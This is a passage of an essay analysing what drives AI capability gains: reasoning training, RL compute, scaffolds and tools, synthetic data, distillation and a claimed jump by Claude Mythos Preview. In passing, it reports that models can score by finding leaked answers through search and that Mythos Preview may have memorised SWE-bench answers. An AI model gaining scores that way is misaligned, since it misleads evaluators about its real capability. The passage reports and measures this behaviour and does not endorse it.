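| Comparison line | Rise per year | Reasoning lead in September 2024 | Reasoning lead in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's non-reasoning line, starting with GPT-4 | 6.4 points | 4.7 points | About 18 points |
| Line starting with Claude 3 Opus | 10.8 points | 4.9 points | About 11 points |

The initial step accounts for about a quarter of the eventual lead with the first line and nearly half with the second. With the second line, the slope changes by about a third instead of more than doubling. Starting at Claude 3 Opus, a low point, probably makes the later trend look steeper than it was. Five of the nine models came out after o1-preview, so their developers may have borrowed methods from reasoning models. But the first four, all released before July 2024, also improved by about 11 points a year.

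Progress seems to have continued at the faster rate even in models without long reasoning. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K2 in July 2025, four months before the reasoning version, Kimi K2 Thinking. The earlier model scored 140.6, less than a point below the steeper line extended to that date and almost three points above Epoch's line.

None of this rules out reinforcement learning as a cause of the earlier speed-up. Developers can use it without producing a model that reasons at length, and Khatri and colleagues cite Kimi K2 as an example of the agentic skills that reinforcement learning brings. Some observers suspected that Anthropic had already used it heavily on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was unusually good at programming. Long reasoning can't explain gains in models that did not use it, but reinforcement learning, better data and pre-training could.

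Reasoning training probably caused most of the step in late 2024, which was equivalent to roughly 6 to 18 months of progress at the old rate. Its share of the faster progress since then is unknown, because the slope of Epoch's reasoning series also reflects other improvements developers made.

### Was the gain a one-off?

Reinforcement learning was cheap to expand because it began as such a small part of training. Each tenfold increase costs more than the last:

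| Reinforcement learning compute, relative to pre-training | Total training compute rises by a factor of |
|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 1.09 |
| From 10% to 100% | 1.8 |
| From 100% to 1,000% | 5.5 |

Developers scaled up reinforcement learning quickly while it was still cheap to do so. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning compute increased more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and by a similar factor from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. At Grok 4's launch in July 2025, xAI showed a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pre-training. The model scored 146.9 on the ECI, two points below the trend for that date, so matching pre-training compute did not produce a jump. Ord argued in October 2025 that one more tenfold increase might still improve reasoning noticeably, but that further increases would no longer be cheap.

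If growth in reinforcement learning compute had driven the whole trend, progress should have slowed by now. o3 scored 4.4 points higher than o1 on the ECI. Even if the extra reinforcement learning caused all of that gain, sustaining 14 points a year this way would require reinforcement learning compute to grow more than a thousandfold every year. The ECI record rose by 12.5 points from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which would have required about a 700-fold increase. A company already using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training could not have paid for that.

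Yet the frontier stayed on its trend until at least June 2026, so something else must have contributed. Better methods may have made reinforcement learning more efficient, as in Khatri and colleagues' experiments. Stronger pre-training may have increased the gains from reinforcement learning, as in the chess models. Meta says its rebuilt pre-training matches the capability of its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. Companies can also let models reason for longer, though each answer then costs more to produce.

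The one-off account therefore explains the initial step but not the 21 months of progress after it. It could still be right about part of the slope if the other improvements happened to arrive as the cheap expansion ended. Only a developer could check this, by applying its 2026 reinforcement learning to a 2024 base model and its 2024 reinforcement learning to a 2026 base model.

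## How much comes from tools and the software around a model?

A model can also improve with no further training if someone changes the software it runs in. By itself, a language model reads text or images and writes text. It can't look up a fact, check a calculation or find out whether its code runs. A scaffold, also called a harness, adds these abilities by running the model in a loop. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The loop continues until the model submits an answer or its budget runs out.

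Search supplies facts that the model never learned, including those newer than its training data. Running code gives exact results where arithmetic in text can go wrong. Notes matter on long jobs because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. The scaffold can save findings in files, or replace earlier work with a summary to make room.

Retrying can matter even more. At 90% accuracy per step, a model completes about 0.5% of 50-step tasks. If the scaffold tests every step, catches 80% of the mistakes and lets the model retry each of those once, the error rate per step falls from 10% to 2.8%. The same model then completes about 24% of the tasks.

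### One task with and without tools

In BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, a model sees pictures of a machine part from several angles and must write a program that rebuilds the part in three dimensions. The score is the volume the original and the copy share, divided by the total volume the two cover together, so a perfect copy scores 1.

Without tools, the model has to estimate every dimension from the pictures, and it submits a program it has never run. If the model's copy of a flat plate is 40% too thick but otherwise correct, the score is 1 ÷ 1.4, or 0.71.

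With tools, the model has the image files, a cropping tool and a place to run code. It can enlarge part of a picture to measure the plate, run its program, fix any errors, and draw the result to compare it with the original. If the second version is only 5% too thick, the score rises to 0.95.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives average scores of 0.437 without tools and 0.843 with them. The previous model, Claude Fable 5, scored 0.376 and 0.675. Giving Fable 5 tools therefore improved the average score almost five times as much as replacing it with Fable 5.1 without tools.

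### The estimates from 2023

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converted the benefits of tools, prompts and scaffolds into compute-equivalent gains. This gain is how much more compute an ordinary model would need to match the improved one. Few papers had tested enough models to measure it directly, so the researchers usually looked for a small model with the improvement that beat a larger model without it.

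One example was Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers had trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests was more than 20-fold. The size of the gains varied greatly between tasks:

| Improvement | Larger gains | Smaller gains |
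|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | None in translation |
| Retrieving similar text from a database | About 43 on one text-prediction test | Almost none on two other tests |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on a set of language tasks | About 2 on two other tests |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | Over 67 on a letter puzzle | About 9 on two mathematics tests, less on others |
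| LATS, a scaffold that explores many attempts | About 400 on multi-step questions, from only two data points | Over 10 on short programming problems |

"AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining" surveyed ways to improve models after their initial training, and found that most raised performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. Adapting the model typically cost less than 1% as much as its original training. Some methods used much more compute per answer, though. LATS, for example, used about 80 times the inference compute on programming problems.

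These factors don't measure general capability. On the slopes used earlier, 20 times the training compute would add about 12 to 20 ECI points, or roughly a year of progress at the recent rate. A calculator and a search engine don't add that much. Davidson and colleagues stress that tools often help only in particular subjects, while extra training helps more broadly. They relied on other researchers' experiments and did not have high confidence in any single estimate. The method also fails when a model can't do the task at all without the scaffold, as with operating laboratory equipment.

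Developers have since built some of these improvements into the models. Reasoning models work step by step without a special prompt, so a "no tools" score from 2026 already reflects a method that Davidson and colleagues counted as an addition to the model.

### Tools compared with a new model

Anthropic has published scores with and without tools for two successive models on several benchmarks. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners in April 2026, compares that model with Claude Opus 4.6. The September card compares Fable 5.1 with Fable 5. The table shows scores as percentages, with BenchCAD's multiplied by 100.

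| Newer model | Benchmark | Older model, no tools | Older model, tools | Newer model, no tools | Newer model, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 40.0 | 53.1 | 56.8 | 64.7 |
| Mythos Preview | CharXiv Reasoning (scientific charts) | 61.5 | 78.9 | 86.1 | 93.2 |
| Mythos Preview | FigQA (biology figures) | 58.5 | 75.1 | 79.7 | 89.0 |
| Mythos Preview | ScreenSpot-Pro (locating items on a screen) | 57.7 | 83.1 | 79.5 | 92.8 |
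| Fable 5.1 | Humanity's Last Exam | 57.8 | 63.8 | 60.9 | 65.0 |
| Fable 5.1 | Chartography (specialised charts) | 36.6 | 84.2 | 42.6 | 86.2 |
| Fable 5.1 | BenchCAD | 37.6 | 67.5 | 43.7 | 84.3 |
| Fable 5.1 | GDP.pdf (professional documents) | 82.7 | 87.1 | 85.4 | 85.1 |

If the older model with tools beats the newer one without them, the tools added more than the new model did, whichever change comes first. By this test, Mythos Preview added more than the tools on three of its four benchmarks, by about 4 to 7 points, and the tools added more on ScreenSpot-Pro. The tools added more than Fable 5.1 did on all four. The results differ mainly because Mythos Preview improved more over its predecessor. On Humanity's Last Exam without tools, it gained 17 points, while Fable 5.1 gained only 3.

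Tools help most when the answer depends on measuring something in an image or checking a draft, as in Chartography and BenchCAD. They added little on GDP.pdf, where the model already has the whole document, and Fable 5.1 did no better with them there. They added less than three points in research mathematics, where Mythos 5.1 (Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards) already scored 91% without them.

Tools appear to help Mythos Preview less than they help Opus 4.6 on every benchmark, partly because scores near 100% have little room to rise. In log-odds, the two models gained about equally from tools on the three image tests. The benefit was clearly smaller for Mythos Preview only on Humanity's Last Exam.

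Other developers' models may benefit more from tools. According to DeepSeek's own figures, quoted in the online listing *HLE With Tools*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 42.7% on the same exam without tools and 60.0% with them.

Search also brings a risk of cheating, because the answers to public tests can leak onto the web. Anthropic blocks sites known to discuss Humanity's Last Exam and marks an answer wrong if the model found it on such a site. Test conditions also change between system cards. In April the model could use up to three million tokens on a question, with regular summaries of its earlier work, while in September the limit was one million, with no summaries. Mythos Preview's 64.7% and Fable 5.1's 65.0% therefore can't be compared fairly.

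### The same model in different scaffolds

Most tests of programming agents can't be run without tools, because the model has to read, edit and run files. Researchers instead compare results across scaffolds (the software around the model). *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33.6% of a set of coding tasks in the weakest of six scaffolds and 53.6% in the strongest. Within a single scaffold, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%. Changing the model therefore added about 24 points, slightly more than the 20-point difference between the weakest and strongest scaffolds.

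*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that scaffolds matter more. Its examples include a 9.5-point range across scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.5, and a gain of 14 to 16 points for Grok 4 when it moved from a public scaffold to one built by its developer, xAI. But different teams built these scaffolds with different budgets, so the results don't show which features helped.

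A more controlled comparison found much smaller effects. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested models in several scaffolds on the same 642 programming tasks. The choice of model explained 2.7% of the variation in success and the scaffold 0.3%, while differences between the tasks explained 32%. Because variance squares differences, the ninefold gap means that the model's typical effect was about three times the scaffold's. Two of the models each scored almost the same in every scaffold, but a third, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one scaffold than in the others. The scaffold had more influence on token use. One model, Kimi K3, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

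Outside programming, the choice of scaffold can matter more:

- On GAIA, which tests general assistants, Starace found differences of up to 28 points for a single model, according to *Mingbird* (2026).
- *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested compliance with banking rules. One model's score ranged from 82% to 94% depending on the scaffold, while another's hardly changed.
- In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score on a customer-service test by 27 percentage points. That was only 4 tasks out of 15, and chance alone could move a score by about 2.

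The evidence conflicts on whether scaffolds change how models rank. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how well model rankings agreed across scaffolds, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, a test of web browsing, where the uncertainty interval ran from almost zero to 0.58. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a study of 33 scaffolds in which the order of the models stayed stable even though their scores were hard to predict.

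Over several generations, better models have probably contributed more than better scaffolds, at least in programming, but between two consecutive releases a change of scaffold can easily matter as much as the new model.

Ordinary test conditions can have effects of the same size. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where models work through a command line, Anthropic measured 82% for Mythos Preview under the standard rules. The score was 92.1% with faulty tasks repaired and time limits raised about fourfold, to four hours. That 10-point gain is more than half of Mythos Preview's 17-point lead over Opus 4.6 under the standard rules. On OfficeQA Pro, a test using old US Treasury documents, the model behind Fable 5 scored 67.1% when it received extracted text and 57.9% when another company tested it with images. Safeguards can also affect scores. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic measured 60.9% for Mythos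 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1, which has different safeguards.

### Training a model to use tools

All these comparisons share a weakness. Developers now train models to use tools, so a tester who takes the tools away also removes the benefit of that training. For example, an older model might score 40% without tools and 50% with them. If its developer gives the next version more practice with tools and changes nothing else, the new model might still score 40% without tools but 65% with them.

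Comparing the two models without tools would show no progress. If we tested only the new model, with and without tools, we would attribute the whole 25-point gain to the tools, though the same tools added only 10 points to the older model's score. The other 15 points came from training, but they appear only when the model has the tools.

On BenchCAD, Claude Opus 5 likewise scored slightly lower than Fable 5 without tools (0.366 against 0.376) but much higher with them (0.821 against 0.675). The tools were the same, so the difference must come from the models. Better training in tool use is a likely explanation, though Opus 5 may instead be better at spotting and fixing its own mistakes.

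The same problem affects comparisons of scaffolds. If xAI trained Grok 4 in its own scaffold, some of the 14-to-16-point advantage comes from the model's familiarity with that scaffold, and another model might gain less from using it. This kind of training may also help explain the lack of acceleration on WeirdML, which allows no external tools. To separate the effect of the training from the effect of the tools, a developer could train two copies of a model, one with practice using tools and one without, and test both with and without the tools.

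### Gains that arrive between releases

A company can install a new scaffold without retraining the model, so it can improve the model overnight, months after its release. Most charts of AI progress don't show these gains because they plot each model once, at its release date.

Suppose model A is released in January and model B in July, and B scores 6 points higher than A when both use the same scaffold. In April, a new scaffold comes out that adds 4 points to either model's score.

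| Scaffold used in the tests | Model A | Model B | Apparent gain in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old scaffold for both | 100 | 106 | 6 |
| New scaffold for both | 104 | 110 | 6 |
| Newest scaffold at each release | 100 | 110 | 10 |

The last row makes July's jump look two thirds larger than the improvement in the model. The first two rows compare the models fairly, but the results with the old scaffold leave out April's gain, and those with the new scaffold date it to January. A user would have seen 100 points in January, 104 in April and 110 in July. To show that, a chart would need to plot each combination of model and scaffold on the date it became available.

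Anthropic faced this choice in April 2026, when it gave models more image-analysis tools and changed how it graded some of the image tests. It retested its older models under the new conditions, which made the comparison with Mythos Preview fair. But a chart that plots the new scores at the older models' release dates would reflect tools that the earlier tests did not include.

Scaffolds built after a safety test can also make its results out of date. Davidson and colleagues therefore proposed a safety buffer, meaning that developers introduce protective measures before a model reaches the capability level they consider dangerous.

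## How much comes from synthetic data and training on other models' outputs?

Developers also improve models by training them on synthetic data, meaning text that other models wrote. This explains much of the recent progress in small models. It may explain a good deal of frontier progress too, but outsiders can't reliably estimate how much.

### The main kinds of synthetic data

For pre-training, a model can rewrite web pages in clearer language or write new material such as textbook chapters. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues at Microsoft, 2024) explains why this might help. A person writing up a mathematics problem may put the answer first, and a model learning to predict the next word would then have to produce the answer before any of the reasoning. A generated solution can put the steps in order. Rewriting a fact from a web forum in the style of a chatbot also makes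 a model trained on the new version more likely to use that fact in a conversation.

For post-training, developers collect reasoning traces, which are worked solutions written by a model. The model attempts each problem several times, a program discards the attempts with wrong answers, and the developer trains on the rest. Even if only one attempt in ten is correct, every final answer in the training set is right, because the checking program supplies information that the model lacked.

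Models can also generate tasks for reinforcement learning, which needs problems that the model solves some of the time. Microsoft's team gave a model existing code and asked it to write the assignment that the code would answer. The team also dropped questions as too easy if all of a model's answers agreed, and as too hard or unclear if none did. It used the results for other kinds of training, but the same methods could produce tasks for reinforcement learning. A model could also generate a whole environment, such as a software project with a planted bug and tests that check whether it has been fixed. Developers have published little about how much such environments contribute.

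Distillation means training a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually stronger. It overlaps with the other kinds of synthetic data, since the teacher can write the textbook chapters or the reasoning traces. The student can learn in a short training run what took the teacher far more compute to learn.

### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

DeepSeek tested distillation against reinforcement learning on the same base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion parameters. It gave one copy more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science. It trained another on 800,000 examples generated with R1, with no reinforcement learning at all. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these scores, in per cent:

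| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

The distilled copy scored higher on every test, and its own training probably took less compute. Like R1-Zero, the first copy had to generate about five million answers during training, while the distilled copy only went through its training examples two or three times. A better reinforcement learning recipe might have narrowed the gap.

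The advantage seems even larger for smaller models. DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning on a model with 7 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. A later attempt on a different model of the same size reached 22.3%, but a model of that size trained on R1's outputs scored 55.5%.

But none of the distilled models matched R1's own 79.8%. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is economical but that going further may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. A frontier company could train a large model privately and distil it into the one it sells. The public would then see a jump in the smaller model, but someone would still have had to build the better teacher model first.

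### Synthetic text in pre-training

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters to compare ordinary web text with two kinds of synthetic text (rephrased web pages and generated textbooks). They measured each model's error in predicting unseen English text.

| Training text | Result compared with web text alone |
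|---|---|
| One third rephrased, two thirds web | Same error with 5 to 10 times less text, on large datasets |
| Rephrased only | No clear improvement |
| One third textbooks, two thirds web | Better after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two thirds textbooks, one third web | Worse |
| Textbooks only | Much worse |

Training worked best when about 30% of the text was rephrased. A generator with 8 billion parameters produced better training text than one with 3 billion, but one with 70 billion did no better than the 8-billion one, and did worse on one kind of text. If the models trained on this text had mainly been learning the generator's abilities, the largest generator should have helped most, so the gain probably came from cleaner and more varied text.

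The 5-to-10-fold saving is likely to be smaller for frontier models. Kang and colleagues compared their mixtures with unfiltered web text, whereas leading developers already filter theirs, and synthetic text helped less as the models grew. However, the study measured prediction error, which may miss benefits for reasoning.

### Phi-4, a small model trained mostly on synthetic data

Microsoft has tried the textbook approach on complete models. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) describes phi-1.5, which was trained on roughly 27 billion tokens, all synthetic except for 6 billion tokens of code. For phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model released in December 2024, synthetic text made up 40% of the pre-training data and rewritten web pages another 15%.

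Epoch AI gives Phi-4 an ECI score of 131.0, compared with 128.8 to 129.4 for three versions of GPT-4o, which Microsoft used as its teacher. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, with 29 times as many parameters, scores 129.0. Phi-4's 90% interval runs from 125.3 to 132.4, so it may not be ahead of either. It is more clearly ahead of phi-3-medium, a Microsoft model of the same size released eight months earlier, which scores 121.0 and whose interval does not overlap with Phi-4's. Microsoft changed the architecture very little, so the ten-point gain must come mainly from some combination of data, post-training and the length of the training run.

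Phi-4 is much less even than its index score suggests:

| Test | Phi-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 56.1 | 50.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 80.4 | 74.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 82.6 | 90.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 63.0 | 84.8 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 3.0 | 39.4 |
| PhiBench (Microsoft's private test) | 56.2 | 72.4 |

Microsoft trained Phi-4 to admit when it does not know a fact, which lowers its SimpleQA score slightly but doesn't explain most of the gap. Synthetic data can teach a small model to reason, but it can't teach facts that it doesn't contain. An experimental 13-billion-parameter model that Microsoft trained only on synthetic data beat phi-3-medium by 4.9 points on MATH and 12.1 on HumanEval but fell 14.8 points behind on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. Adding rewritten web pages to the training data halved the TriviaQA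 loss.

### Better data or familiar questions?

A model can also score well because its training data contains the test questions. Developers search the data for long runs of words that match a benchmark, but this search can miss reworded questions. Synthetic data makes reworded questions more likely, because the model that produces it may have learned the benchmark questions and can restate them.

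Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for items that give the solution to a test question in different words. In all of the post-training data and 1% of the pre-training data, they found at least one such item for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of problems from the programming site CodeForces. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. One reinforcement learning dataset also contained about half of a logic test word for word, an error that Olmo's developers have since fixed.

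The researchers then trained models on reworded duplicates of some questions from MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, and tested the models on the remaining questions. With about 4 duplicates per 10,000 training items, the rate they estimated for real data, scores on the unseen questions rose by 10 to 11 percentage points. In the experiments with more duplicates, scores on related tests mostly did not rise. The models had apparently learned the style of the benchmark without becoming much better at reasoning.

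That experiment shows how large the effect could be, but published MuSR scores aren't necessarily ten points too high. The team found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo's data. The effects on MBPP were smaller, and the related test they used for MuSR was so hard that Olmo 3 scored near chance on it. Some of the gain in the main experiments may come from distillation, because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked answers.

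Microsoft's best evidence for Phi-4's ability is its result on a mathematics competition held in November 2024, after the team had collected all the training data. Phi-4 outscored much larger models, so it had not simply memorised old answers. But the new competition has the same style as earlier ones, so a model with only the shallow skill that Spiesberger and colleagues describe could also do well on it. Phi-4's result on PhiBench is more troubling, because it finished 16 points behind GPT-4o on a test that should have favoured it. Microsoft's staff wrote most of the PhiBench questions and used the test to guide Phi-4's development. Phi-4's mathematical ability is probably mostly real, but it appears equal to GPT-4o in good part because the ECI emphasises mathematics and reasoning.

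Overlap between training data and test problems can also make a gain look smaller than it is. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 and about 75% on a 2025 version released after its training, while V3 fell from 39% to 22%. The 2025 comparison used only 15 questions, so chance may explain V3's drop. But if V3 had seen some of the 2024 problems in training, the gap between the models on the 2024 test understates what reasoning training added.

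### Compute spent on someone else's model

Most estimates of training compute leave out the compute used to generate the data and to train the teacher. For the examples in DeepSeek's distillation experiment, these costs were very unequal:

| Stage | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Creating the training examples | 5,000 |
| Training R1-Zero and R1 | 142,000 |
| Pre-training V3 | About 2.7 million |

The last figure follows from the estimate that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much compute as its pre-training. An analyst who counts only the 32-billion-parameter student's compute will see a large gain from almost no compute and attribute it to better algorithms, when much of the gain came from compute that DeepSeek used on another model.

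How much of the teacher's cost to include depends on whether the company already has the teacher. A company that has it pays only for the new examples, but the full cost matters for one trying to reach that level for the first time. The teacher's cost can also be spread over several models. DeepSeek used the same examples for six students, and according to *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025), Microsoft reused Phi-4's synthetic data for a smaller model.

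In pre-training, the hidden share of compute depends on the relative sizes of the generator and the model being trained. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and generating text takes about two. Kang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter generator, so writing one token took about 14 billion operations, and processing the original page added roughly as much again per token. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on that token took only 6 billion. If a third of the text is rephrased and the model trains on it once, the total compute per token is about 2.6 times the visible compute, and the 5-to-10-fold saving in compute shrinks to between two- and fourfold. For a model with 300 billion active parameters, the same rephrasing would add only about half a per cent.

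Phi-4 falls between these cases. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that training the model took 21 days on 1,920 GPUs, or nearly a million GPU-hours, and Microsoft generated about 400 billion tokens of synthetic text for it. If the generator used 100 billion parameters per token, generating that text once took about a tenth as much compute as training Phi-4. If Microsoft's process of drafting, criticising and discarding produced ten tokens for each one it kept, generation took about as much compute as training. Neither estimate includes the compute used to train GPT-4o.

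### Does quality fall when models train on generated text?

Models that keep learning from earlier models' outputs can lose rare knowledge. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain fact, and each new model learns from 1,000 documents written by the previous one. There is a 37% chance (0.999^1000) that none of the first 1,000 documents mentions the fact, in which case later models cannot recover it. Mistakes can also build up from one model to the next. Researchers call this degradation model collapse. Kang and colleagues cite one experiment in which a small model collapsed even when only 1% of its training data was synthetic.

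Mixing in real text allows lost facts to reappear. If 700 of the 1,000 documents come from the original source each time, the fact has about a 50% chance of appearing in each round, even if earlier rounds lost it. Kang and colleagues found no deterioration from rephrased text, and they project that most mixtures would eventually reach a lower error than web text alone. Their results for textbook-style text, however, resembled what collapse theory predicts. They tested only one round of training, so they can't rule out damage that builds up over many rounds.

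Filtering helps because it removes mistakes before the next model learns them. While developing R1, DeepSeek trained the V3 base model afresh on a set that included filtered answers from an intermediate version of R1. The new model scored 78.1% on AIME, up from 74.0% for the version that supplied the answers, but its SimpleQA score fell from 28.2% to 24.9%. The set also included other examples, so the comparison is not exact, but the results resemble the pattern in Phi-4, where reasoning improved and recall of facts weakened.

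Filters work best where a program can check the answer. For questions without a reliable solution, Microsoft kept the answer that most attempts produced, which preserves any mistake the model makes consistently. Microsoft also found that minor errors in the source text could badly damage the documents generated from it. The evidence suggests that filtering and mixing can prevent collapse in mathematics and programming, at least for a few rounds. The evidence is much weaker for factual knowledge and for work that requires judgement.

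### Why this cause is the hardest to measure from outside

Outsiders cannot inspect a closed model's training data, though they can run the model in a different scaffold, limit the length of its answers, or estimate its training compute from its developer's hardware. The model's answers may resemble another model's, but this resemblance does not show how many model-generated examples it was trained on or how much they helped.

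Even the developer may not know how much of a model's training data came from other models. DeepSeek did not deliberately put synthetic data into V3's pre-training, but noticed that some web pages in it contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. V3 may therefore have learned from those models by accident. To test reinforcement learning without this problem, DeepSeek had to go back to a base model released in August 2024, before the first reasoning models.

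The effects of generated data are also attributed to other causes. DeepSeek believes that V3 learned to produce plausible solutions from the reasoning in its pre-training text, and that reinforcement learning then strengthened them. If another model wrote some of that text, part of R1's gain over V3 comes from distillation, although every comparison of the two models credits it to reinforcement learning. To separate the effects of distillation and reinforcement learning, a developer would have to remove the generated text and repeat both the pre-training and the reinforcement learning.

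## Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump, and what caused it?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. The model scored about five months ahead of the trend in Anthropic's earlier models, but probably only one or two months ahead of the industry trend. Judging by later models, this seems to have been a one-off gain rather than the start of faster progress. The cause is less certain, because Anthropic has not published the model's size or training compute.

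### How Anthropic measured the gain

The Anthropic ECI (AECI) uses the same statistical method as the public index. Anthropic combined data on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI, with results from hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. Few benchmarks and models appear in both datasets, so AECI scores can't be compared directly with public ones.

Anthropic then plotted its own record-holders over time, using each model's best score across its reasoning settings. It fitted one straight line to the models before a breakpoint and another to the models after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means that progress doubled in speed. Anthropic tried the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

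The company also checked whether the result held when it removed groups of benchmarks and models. It also rebuilt the index as it would have stood at each earlier release, to see whether every new model looks like a break at first. It describes the ratio as relatively stable, but says the size of the bend varied significantly under these changes. Both can be true if the bend was always there but sometimes much smaller.

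Mythos Preview's score is uncertain because most of the benchmarks are too easy for it. In June, Anthropic put the score at 158.9, with a 95% interval of 156.2 to 162.8. That interval comes from refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. It doesn't account for the chance that the benchmarks as a whole could favour the model, and Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty.

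### Why the ratio depends on the breakpoint

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the slopes behind the lowest and highest ratios. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the breakpoint one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4. The earlier slope hardly changes, but the later one more than doubles because it depends on so few models, with only Mythos Preview coming after Opus 4.6.

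Suppose that every model follows the old trend except the last, which lands some months ahead. Joining the breakpoint to that last model gives

slope ratio = 1 + months ahead ÷ months since the breakpoint

Later in April, Anthropic published a trend line fitted to eight earlier models. The line rose by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, a lead of about 5.1 months.

| Breakpoint | Months before Mythos Preview | Ratio from the formula | Anthropic's ratio |
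|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| A model released a year earlier | 12.0 | 1.4 | Not tested |

The same lead can therefore look like a 40% speed-up or a more than threefold one, depending on where the line starts. The 4.3 figure is probably too high even for the shortest window. At 67.4 points a year, scores would have risen by 11 points in two months, but *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts the rise at about 8, based on Anthropic's chart.

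The lead over the trend in months is a better measure of the gain. Mythos Preview's lead was five months, with a range of roughly three to eight and a half based on Anthropic's interval for the model's score. That range doesn't account for error in the trend line. On the public index, o1 had led the older trend by about a year and four months.

### Smaller leads on public benchmarks

*How good is Mythos?*, an outside analysis from May 2026, used Epoch's code to estimate a public ECI score from the benchmark results Anthropic published. It also compared the model's results on individual tests with the trend.

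| Measure | Months ahead of trend |
|---|---|
| AECI, compared with earlier Anthropic models | 5 (about 3 to 8.5) |
| Public ECI, estimated from shared benchmarks | 1 (−1 to 3.7) |
| Public ECI, with some benchmarks added or replaced | 2 (0.3 to 4.5) |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 10 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder programming tasks) | 3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 1.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 1.6 |

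The ten-month lead on SWE-bench Verified is the least trustworthy. Scores there had barely moved for almost a year, so any sizeable gain would look like many months of progress. OpenAI had also found serious faults in at least 82 of the 500 problems. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so even if it solved all 418 of the others, it must also have passed about 52 of the faulty ones. *How good is Mythos?* suggests that the model had memorised some answers, while Anthropic says memorisation was not the main reason for the improvement.

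On other tests, Mythos Preview was not ahead. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released soon afterwards, scored slightly higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (82.7% against 82%). On OSWorld, which tests computer use, Mythos Preview was about on trend.

Mythos Preview's lead over the trend also depends on the date assigned to it. The trend uses the dates on which other models became generally available, but Mythos Preview went only to selected partners. Anthropic staff had been using an early version since 24 February, and the public got its successor, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. Moving Mythos Preview's date from April to June would remove a lead of one or two months. Moving it to February would add about six weeks to the lead, but the other models would then need internal dates too.

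One of Anthropic's own tests shows no clear break from the earlier trend. Models had to speed up the training code of a small language model. When Anthropic later reran the test on identical hardware, the average speed-up was 16-fold for Opus 4.5, 31-fold for Opus 4.6 and 61-fold for Mythos Preview. The speed-up nearly doubled with each new model, and the releases were two to two and a half months apart.

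### Two conflicting cybersecurity estimates

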